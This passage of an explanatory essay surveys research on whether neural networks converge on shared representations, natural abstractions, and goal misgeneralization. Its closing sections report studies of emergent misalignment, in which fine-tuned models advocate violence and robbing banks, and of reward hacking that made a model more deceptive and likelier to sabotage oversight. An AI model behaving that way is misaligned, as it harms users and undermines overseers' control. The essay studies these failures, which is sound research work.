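Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which removes the direct evidence for the circle. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (The researchers left "May" out when finding the circle's axes, because "may" is also a verb.)

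The circle survived because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The full table covered 25,000 words, and the test changed only 144 of its 625 million entries. Karkada and colleagues proved that such a change becomes negligible as the number of seasonal words grows. A learner can therefore recover a relation from indirect evidence, as small transformers did with the missing cases of the cellular automaton.

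*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. One example is the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. Moving all the chords up by the same interval leaves their co-occurrence statistics roughly unchanged, as does an inversion that swaps major and minor chords. A co-occurrence table with exactly these symmetries has only 19 independent numbers instead of 300, but it captured 82% of the variation in the real table.

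The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. In the leading plane, the chords follow the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.91 in a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

The stars are a harder case. Earlier work had found that language models arrange stars and constellations on something like a sphere. Storan and colleagues show that if the word statistics depend only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. They found the predicted sequence of harmonics in five of seven language models. The same pattern appeared more faintly in four stargazing guides, but they had chosen these from 24 astronomy books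 because the guides' word statistics matched positions in the sky. In a sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large, the word statistics barely matched those positions. Two models can therefore differ because only one was trained on stargazing guides.

The theory is exact only for word-embedding models, and only for groups of words with a suitable symmetry, which most words may lack. Larger language models also adjust their representations to context. But where the symmetry exists, the theory explains why models with very different architectures arrive at representations with the same shape.

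### Correcting the similarity scores

Measuring agreement more broadly is difficult because some scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Width, the number of dimensions in each vector, can inflate similarity scores. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. If there are far more dimensions than inputs, each network's table of similarities therefore looks much the same, with every input similar only to itself. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole tables, then gives a high score. Some models in Huh and colleagues' comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were images. Nearest-neighbour scores largely avoid this problem, since their chance level of $k/(n-1)$ doesn't depend on width.

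The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with six layers each give 36 pairs, and two with 24 layers each give 576. The highest of 576 chance scores will usually be larger than the highest of 36.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They assign each image a random caption, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves the networks' width and depth unchanged. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and record the highest score. After many shuffles, they set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If $s$ is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

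$$\max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

Suppose two large models have a similarity score of 0.5 and two small models have a score of 0.3. If the thresholds are 0.4 for the large models and 0.1 for the small ones, the corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.22, so the small models are more alike.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between its scores and a ranking of the language models by ability:

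| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The whole table of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

There is therefore little evidence left that better models agree more on the overall layout, though there is still evidence that they agree more on neighbours. The models did not agree on exact distances, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian representation hypothesis", that networks are converging on which things are near which. They present it as a refinement, because networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours.

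*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar point. It ranks measures of agreement from weak to strict, with shared nearest neighbours near the weak end. Whether two separately trained models pass a stricter test depends on their objective and training procedure, so the data alone do not determine how much the models will have in common.

### How near is a neighbour?

Even the surviving agreement may be coarser than it seems. With 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%. A photo of a car may have any other car as its neighbour, because a collection that small contains nothing closer. With a million images, the two models can have good matches that are different cars, such as one in the same pose for the vision network and one with a caption about the same make for the language model.

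Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 to 15 million images while still counting the ten nearest neighbours. The overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. But overlaps between two vision networks or between two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection did not make agreement impossible. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language hardly changed as the collection grew.

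They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The evidence about details is somewhat mixed, though. When they ranked the distances between images within a single category, vision and language models agreed 77% to 85% as much as different vision networks agreed with each other. Across all categories together, the figure was only 51% to 58%.

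Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that agreement would keep rising as language models improved. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not follow the earlier trend, and their agreement with vision networks levelled off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace at least part of this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with their agreement with a vision network:

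| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and agreement |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The shortened captions worked almost as well as the full ones, so length can't explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues suggest that captions need to be clean and describe what is visible. Agreement also rose with scores on science questions, but not with scores on a mathematics test. This makes sense if the two kinds of model share knowledge about objects and scenes, which is little help with arithmetic.

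With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models was just above 0.3. This is higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues found for two models of the same kind of data. Herbst and colleagues restore the trend for newer models, but they again used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so they do not answer Koepke and colleagues' objection about detail.

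### Agreement on unfamiliar matter

All these comparisons use fairly ordinary images and captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins to test whether models still agree on out-of-distribution inputs. Some of the models take the positions of atoms, some chemical formulas written as text, and some protein sequences.

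On materials like those in their training data, the models that predicted energy most accurately had representations closest to the best model's. Weak models had representations that differed from those of the good models and from each other. Some of this is unsurprising, since the representations came from the last hidden layer, where any model that predicts energy well must encode much of the same information. But models that read formulas as text also had representations notably similar to those of models that take atomic positions.

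Edamadaka and colleagues then gave the materials models larger and more complex molecules, very different from most of their training data. Nearly all the models made poor predictions, yet their representations contained almost the same information as each other. The representations had collapsed into a simpler form that left out features needed to describe the molecules. Models with the same training data had the most similar representations on familiar materials, but on the unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture did. This is consistent with ReLU and tanh networks extrapolating differently.

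Agreement between two models isn't evidence that their representations are accurate. Two people who can't read Russian might both sort a pile of Russian words by length, and their results would match perfectly, but only because neither can use the words' meanings. Two networks can agree because both have picked up the same real feature of a molecule or because both have missed it. Shuffling can't distinguish these cases because it removes only agreement due to chance, and two people who sort by length agree far more than chance predicts.

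The result again depends on the measure. The models agreed more on close neighbours for the familiar materials, but more on the overall layout for the unfamiliar molecules. A researcher who looked only at the overall layout could conclude that the models performed better on the unfamiliar molecules. Checking their predictions against known energies would reveal the mistake. Someone who uses one model to check another on unusual inputs could also mistake agreement for accuracy, especially if the two have similar architectures.

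### Shared relations or a shared picture of reality?

Some critics accept that representations are converging but dispute what they are converging on. *Reality and Practice* (2026) argues that Huh and colleagues' mathematics concerns only relations. Their method compares networks by the similarities between inputs, and the shared endpoint they derive is a table of how often things occur together. The mathematics does not require an ideal reality behind the table. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper proposes that images and words are linked by what people do with them in a physical world. On this view, models converge on a system of use, which can change as people's practices change. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that different models share a structure of relations but rejects the Platonic account of it.

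In the season example, the relations among the seasons can't determine which season is which. If we rename winter as spring, spring as summer, summer as autumn and autumn as winter, the table of similarities stays the same. The symmetry that produces the circle is also why we can't tell which point on it is winter. Words such as "ski" and "snow" can identify winter, but only by adding relations to other words.

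Huh and colleagues' position is closer to this than the name suggests. They allow that an "event" in their idealized world may be just a label for observations that belong together, with no physical meaning beyond that. On that reading, the shared statistics are the reality in question, and much of the dispute is about the word "Platonic". Similarity scores can't provide the evidence needed for the stronger reading, which is that models recover what is really behind the observations.

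*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains why, using a philosophical puzzle called the disjunction problem. Suppose a network produces the same pattern of activity when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night. The pattern could mean "horse", in which case the network is sometimes wrong, or "horse or dimly lit cow", in which case it is always right. Both readings fit the same correlations, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds. Even if a second network's pattern matches perfectly, we still don't know what either pattern represents. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to examine how models use their representations in tasks, as in Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test on planetary orbits.

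## Does the world supply concepts that any learner would find?

A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each one. But someone who wants to know whether a sealed bottle of air will burst needs only the pressure, and someone who wants to know whether it is too hot to pick up needs only the temperature. In the natural abstraction hypothesis, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that many of our concepts are like pressure and temperature, and that other learners would find them too.

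*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the natural abstraction hypothesis into several claims. One is that distant things depend on a system only through a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs is moving. Another is that a wide range of learners use the same summaries. The last is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and speech.

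Any of these could be true without the next. A gas could have a convenient summary that some learners never use, and all neural networks could learn a summary that no person has thought of. Chan and colleagues also note that the shared summaries need to be distinct from one another. For example, a turning gear has a speed and a temperature. If one learner tracked the speed plus half the temperature, another the speed plus a third of it, and so on, there would be endless slightly different concepts and no reason to expect two learners to match. The hypothesis requires nearly all learners to track speed and temperature separately.

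Children can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. This is some evidence for shared concepts, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of learner because children have very similar brains.

### Why only a summary travels far

The claim about distant things rests on locality, this time in physics. Objects directly affect only what is near them, so an event can influence a distant place only through a long chain of steps, most of which add noise. Suppose a row of people pass on a yes-or-no message, and each handover has a 10% chance of reversing it. The message is right about 55% of the time after ten handovers and about 51% after twenty, which is hardly better than guessing. If everyone passed it on perfectly, it would stay right however long the row was.

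Wentworth's telephone theorem, which Chan and colleagues proved in full, generalizes this. In any chain where each stage depends only on the one before, information about the start can never increase, so the amount eventually levels off. The theorem shows that each stage then has a summary that keeps all the remaining information and settles towards a fixed value. For example, in a sealed, insulated container of gas, collisions quickly scramble the paths of individual molecules but leave the total energy unchanged, so the energy still matters long after the original paths have stopped mattering.

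### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a more precise definition of such a summary. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of a gas. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

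$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, with at most a small uncertainty $\epsilon$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from either region, and once we know it, the details of one region don't help us predict the details of the other. If the amount of gas is also unknown, the natural latent is temperature and pressure together.

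To check the conditions in a simple case, suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. We draw one coin and toss it repeatedly. Before we know its kind, the first toss has a 50% chance of heads, but after one head, the chance of another is 82%. Once we know the kind, the chance is 90% or 10% whatever the earlier tosses were, so the kind of coin exactly mediates the relation between tosses.

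Whether it is also redundant depends on how many tosses we group together. If we divide the tosses into two batches, the uncertainty that remains after seeing one batch is:

| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty about the kind of coin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits |
| 11 | 0.0015 bits |

The kind of coin is a poor natural latent for two single tosses but a very good one for two batches of 11.

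Wentworth and Lorell work through a case where a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most of the first batch were heads. Once we know the second batch, the average uncertainty about whether the first was mostly heads is only 0.058 bits, mainly because of coins that are close to fair. "Mostly heads" is therefore nearly redundant, but it does not mediate, because even if we know the coin favours heads, 900 heads in the first batch is a good reason to expect about 900 in the second. The bias, rounded to a suitable precision, comes much closer to meeting both conditions.

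### Translating between two learners

The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who may explain the same observations in different ways. It assumes that they divide the observations into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that they make the same predictions about them, and that each learner's latent mediates between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

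Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the two kinds of coin, while Bob thinks about how the metal is distributed inside the coin. Bob's latent makes the two batches of tosses independent, so it must contain everything that links them. That includes the kind of coin, which can be worked out from either batch. Bob's latent must therefore determine the kind of coin, with at most about 0.003 bits of uncertainty remaining for batches of 11 tosses.

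The converse also holds. Bob can use the whole first batch, $X_1$, as his latent, because once we know $X_1$, $X_2$ can't help us predict it. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone. By the same argument, it must be a function of $X_2$ alone, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

The proof still works if Bob simply memorizes the first batch, because Alice's concept is a function of what he has stored. But we would hardly say that Bob has the concept. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits could similarly look back at a planet's past positions. The theorem can therefore hold for a network that has never worked out the quantity in question.

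The theorem also applies only to the distribution on which Alice and Bob agree, so two learners whose concepts are fully translatable on familiar data can still behave differently on an out-of-distribution input. For example, if the sun's mass is known, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of a planet can be translated perfectly into each other. The planet's position and velocity at one moment determine its ellipse and when it reaches each point on it, and these in turn determine the position and velocity at that moment. But only Newton's description still works if a second sun appears.

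### Which criticisms have been answered?

In 2023, Chan and colleagues argued that the theory supported much less of the hypothesis than readers tended to assume. Some of its results held only at infinite distance, so they didn't cover concepts like a gear's speed, which matters only nearby. The results about latents had only informal proofs. Wentworth largely agreed, and the 2025 paper fixes both problems with full proofs and error bounds for finite systems.

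Other criticisms still stand, including one about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. Their positions share information, because either one reveals the side. But the particles can also be described by their midpoint and the distance between them, and those two variables may share no information. Wentworth replied that locality determines the right description, because the world comes in neighbouring patches and mixing several distant patches into one variable would be strange. This is plausible for many purposes, but physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the learners already agree on the variables.

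The theory also doesn't account for how hard a translation is to compute. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't break the code can't use it. Similarly, Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's and still be impossible to extract in practice.

The theory also doesn't explain why concepts should be distinct. For two pieces of a turning gear, the natural latent is speed and temperature together. The sum and difference of the two numbers (in some chosen units) contain the same information, so they are an equally natural latent. Goodman's riddle has the same form, because anyone who knows the date can translate "green" and "blue" into "grue" and "bleen" and back. The theorem guarantees that the translation exists but gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

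The largest gap is that no theorem shows that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that they would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts of a system, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to store it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from every part, so it suits a learner that can't rely on any single observation. *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023) addresses part of this problem, namely when agents with different goals would prefer to keep the same information if they had to discard some.

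### Sharks and dolphins

Learners might also agree on concepts for reasons that have less to do with the world. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), Jan Kulveit compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but look alike because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid also hunt in the sea but look nothing like either, because the shark's shape depends on having a backbone, which squid lack. Kulveit suggests that concepts converge in the same way when learners have similar data, pressures and aims, and few solutions are available.

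Kulveit would therefore expect aliens in our universe to discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they were also about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they should have concepts like liquids, containers and tools. He would expect them to have the concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

Kulveit's hypothesis is weaker than Wentworth's, and most of the evidence for agreement between models fits both. Separately trained networks agree to some extent about which inputs are similar, but they also share training data, designs and methods. If they agree only for these reasons, they may stop agreeing when engineers change the architecture or optimize a model harder, which would matter a great deal for the concept of goodness.

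One commenter on the essay replied that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, since any learner benefits from predicting well and saving time and memory. The commenter added that if learners had to share more than this, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. Another commenter argued that convergent wings and the physics of flight are two sides of the same phenomenon. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* makes a similar point about animals from separate lineages that all evolved into crabs, whose similarity needs explaining because their ancestors differed.

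Differences in goals may also matter less than they seem. Suppose a learner cares only about where one gas molecule will be in a minute. Wentworth argues that temperature, pressure and volume are still the best things to track, because collisions make the molecule's path unpredictable from any realistic measurement. Differences in senses can also shrink. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it.

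These replies are most convincing for physical quantities like temperature, and less so for money or promises, which matter mainly to a learner that has to predict people. Learners can also all face the same pressure and still reach different solutions, as squid show.

### When pictures of apples become toasters

Kulveit's main evidence comes from vision. An image classifier will usually label a photo of an apple as a person would. But someone who knows the classifier's weights can make it label the photo a toaster, with high confidence, by changing the pixels so slightly that a person barely notices. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. The classifier's concept of an apple therefore matches a person's on ordinary photos but differs on pictures altered to produce a disagreement.

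Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suspected that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks partly because they are trained on single, still images. People see an object from many distances and with constant small eye movements. To imitate this, they gave a network four copies of each image together, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with added noise and small random shifts. They also combined the predictions of several layers, because an attack that changes the final output from "dog" to "car" often leaves earlier layers still responding to the image as a dog.

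They reported that the network classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a standard attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the figure was 48%. The attacks also began to look meaningful. For example, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and left the white areas as snow. Kulveit concludes that learners converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if they have to handle several scales at once.

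However, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of the robustness was an illusion. They trained networks with the released code and tried stronger attacks on 100 test images from each collection:

| Attack | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| The standard attack used originally | 61.8% | 47.9% |
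| Best combination of stronger attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An attack normally calculates which small pixel changes would most increase the network's error. The random noise and the unusual way of combining layers made this calculation unreliable, so the standard attack missed changes that would have fooled the network. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked a version of the network that averaged its layers' predictions, and averaged over many runs to cancel the noise. The resulting pictures also fooled the original network. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger networks behind the highest published scores, because neither those networks nor their training code had been released.

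Some of the original result still holds. Many of the changes look meaningful, such as those that turn a cat into a dog, although others look like noise. Zhang and colleagues also accept that using several resolutions helps visualize what a network responds to and generate images. But a network can be easy to fool even when the attacks on it look meaningful, as was the case with an earlier defence called ME-Net.

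This makes the example stronger evidence that human and machine concepts diverge under pressure, because they diverged even in a network designed to see more as people do. It is also much weaker evidence that the right architecture would bring them together.

Adversarial examples also often fool several different networks without fooling people. The networks must therefore share some features that people don't use. Their similar training could explain this. But the features could also be real regularities in images, which would support the claim that learners converge and count against the claim that they converge on *human* concepts.

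### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

More agreement between similar models won't settle the question. A better test would compare different kinds of learners on the same world. Researchers could simulate a gas, where they can calculate the natural latents in advance, and train models with different architectures, objectives and sensors to predict distant regions from limited memory. They could then check whether temperature is easy to read from each model's internal activity. They would also need a comparison quantity that similar models tend to share but that is not a natural latent, such as a quirk of how the data were recorded.

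If Wentworth is right, every model that predicts well should represent temperature, however it was built, while agreement about the quirk should disappear as the models become less alike. If agreement depends mainly on shared pressures and designs, some models should predict equally well without an easily readable representation of temperature. The researchers could then search adversarially for arrangements of molecules that one model represents as hot and another as cold. Finding many such arrangements among physically possible states would suggest that the models' concepts of temperature only overlap, like the classifier's concept of an apple and ours.

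The closest existing evidence comes from the models of molecules and materials, and it is mixed. On familiar materials, models that took different kinds of input agreed, which favours the natural abstraction hypothesis. On unfamiliar molecules, whether models agreed depended on their architecture, which fits Kulveit's view better. However, the models made poor predictions about those molecules, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about learners that predict well.

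## What happens to a learned goal when situations change?

A model can have suitable concepts and still pursue the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. An agent that can distinguish coins from walls still has to learn from its rewards which of them to head for. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the rewards can't determine which one the agent learns, just as data from positive values of $x$ can't determine whether a function is $x^2$ or $x|x|$. The agent's inductive bias then determines which goal it pursues when the situation changes.

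Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both this failure and a different one, loss of skill, in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide as skilfully as before, even though its falling score was one of its inputs. Its skill made the result worse than doing nothing, which would have scored about zero.

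### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

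A program generated the levels, so the agent had seen plenty of variety, but the coin's position never varied. In a later experiment with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

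Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and higher shares helped further. The difference in reward behind this change is tiny. If an agent that runs to the end happens to touch a randomly placed coin half the time, it loses half its reward in 2% of the levels, or 1% of its total. Without such levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses no reward, so training does not correct it.

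A few unusual examples aren't always enough to change what an agent learns. In a maze game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, probably because this still brought it close to the cheese most of the time.

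Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in a game where apples earn points, monsters cost points and shields protect against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, went on collecting shields in 200-step games after the monsters were gone. It had earned points for apples and never for shields, so its training data contained the information needed to separate the two goals, but an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in short games. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, didn't have the problem.

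To decide whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$. One is that it pursues some reward $R$, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule $d$ that aims at nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability of each reward or rule before anyone has seen the path. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average in the new situation but the agent earns little of the intended reward. This is a test of behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing a goal internally. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn to do the task with a little more training.

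The four-premise argument predicts that failure is possible in all these games, because the training data don't determine the answer in the new ones. Researchers proposed the maze test before anyone ran it, so the explanation predates the result. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that depend on simpler features or that give more frequent feedback. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Locality might explain this, since one pixel can identify a colour, while a shape takes several, but the experiment didn't test that idea.

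One remedy is to search for training situations in which the intended goal and competing goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and finds that this helps. In CoinRun, these would be levels where the coin is not in its usual place.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

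The same ambiguity arises with language models. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten example dialogues about sums such as $j + o - 6$, each with exactly two unknowns. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values and then give the answer. For $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" All ten examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first". *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer match to CoinRun, in which the correct option in a multiple-choice test was always A and a model learned to pursue that position.

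In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, and did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

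Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, and the subtle errors caused slightly more. GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars, for example, recommended robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

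Reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading, can also have wider effects. Domingues and colleagues list a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic among the demonstrations of emergent misalignment. There, the misalignment followed from reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses to build its models. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. Reward hacking on real coding tasks made their model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues did not count a stated desire for more power as misalignment.

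These results have the same form as CoinRun. "Give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice" fit the training examples equally well. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions directly and found that models reach the broad one more easily and that it is more stable, according to the summary of their work in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the broad solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a model that fitted the examples as well but was clearly less misaligned elsewhere.

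A preference for rules with few features would explain this. The broad rule depends on one feature, the badness of the advice, while the narrow rule also depends on the subject, much as "grue" depends on the date as well as the kind of stone. But this explanation came after the result, and it assumes that the model already has a single feature covering both faulty code and bank robbery. If the model had separate features for each kind of badness, the narrow rule would be simpler. Compositional structure could even lead to the opposite prediction, since a learner that keeps the subject separate from the quality of the answer should be able to change one combination and leave the others alone.

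### A character already learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a rival account of where such a feature comes from. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and predicting it well requires modeling the people and fictional characters in it. Later training picks out and refines one character, the helpful assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, we should therefore ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question, because training will make the assistant more like that character.

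A model's estimate of the assistant's character could change quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model initially gives a 99% probability that the assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 1% probability that it is a malicious one. The conscientious programmer adds an unrequested security flaw to one program in 100, and the malicious one to half of them. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability that the programmer is malicious to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability would stay at 1%. This matches a known remedy called inoculation prompting. When researchers change the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

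A structure-of-data explanation also fits stranger cases well. In late 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in their work on "weird generalization" that fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names could make it behave as if it were in the 19th century. For instance, its answers could include the claim that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Old bird names and old facts occur in texts of the same period, just as "ski" and "snow" occur near the names of winter months. Neither account seems to have predicted the result in advance, though, and Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment by accident.

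Evidence from inside the models supports the idea that the characters come from text. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's internal activity for features that grew stronger after training on wrong answers. Of the ten that controlled misalignment best, the strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through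 LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that such features form early in the first stage of training and can still steer the finished model.

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters. The assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled, although the stories contained no direct evidence about the assistant. This result fits the idea that a model uses the same representations for the assistant as for other characters. It is harder to explain with the narrower claim that the model treats each training example as evidence of who the assistant is.

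The two accounts overlap, because an author's character is a regularity in text. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, it is roughly a natural latent for two passages by the same person. Either passage gives clues to the character, and the character explains much of what the passages have in common. But we can't predict from locality, symmetry and compositional structure alone that people who plant security flaws also tend to wish others harm. To predict that, we need to know about people, or at least about how they appear in text.

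### How far does the misbehaviour spread?

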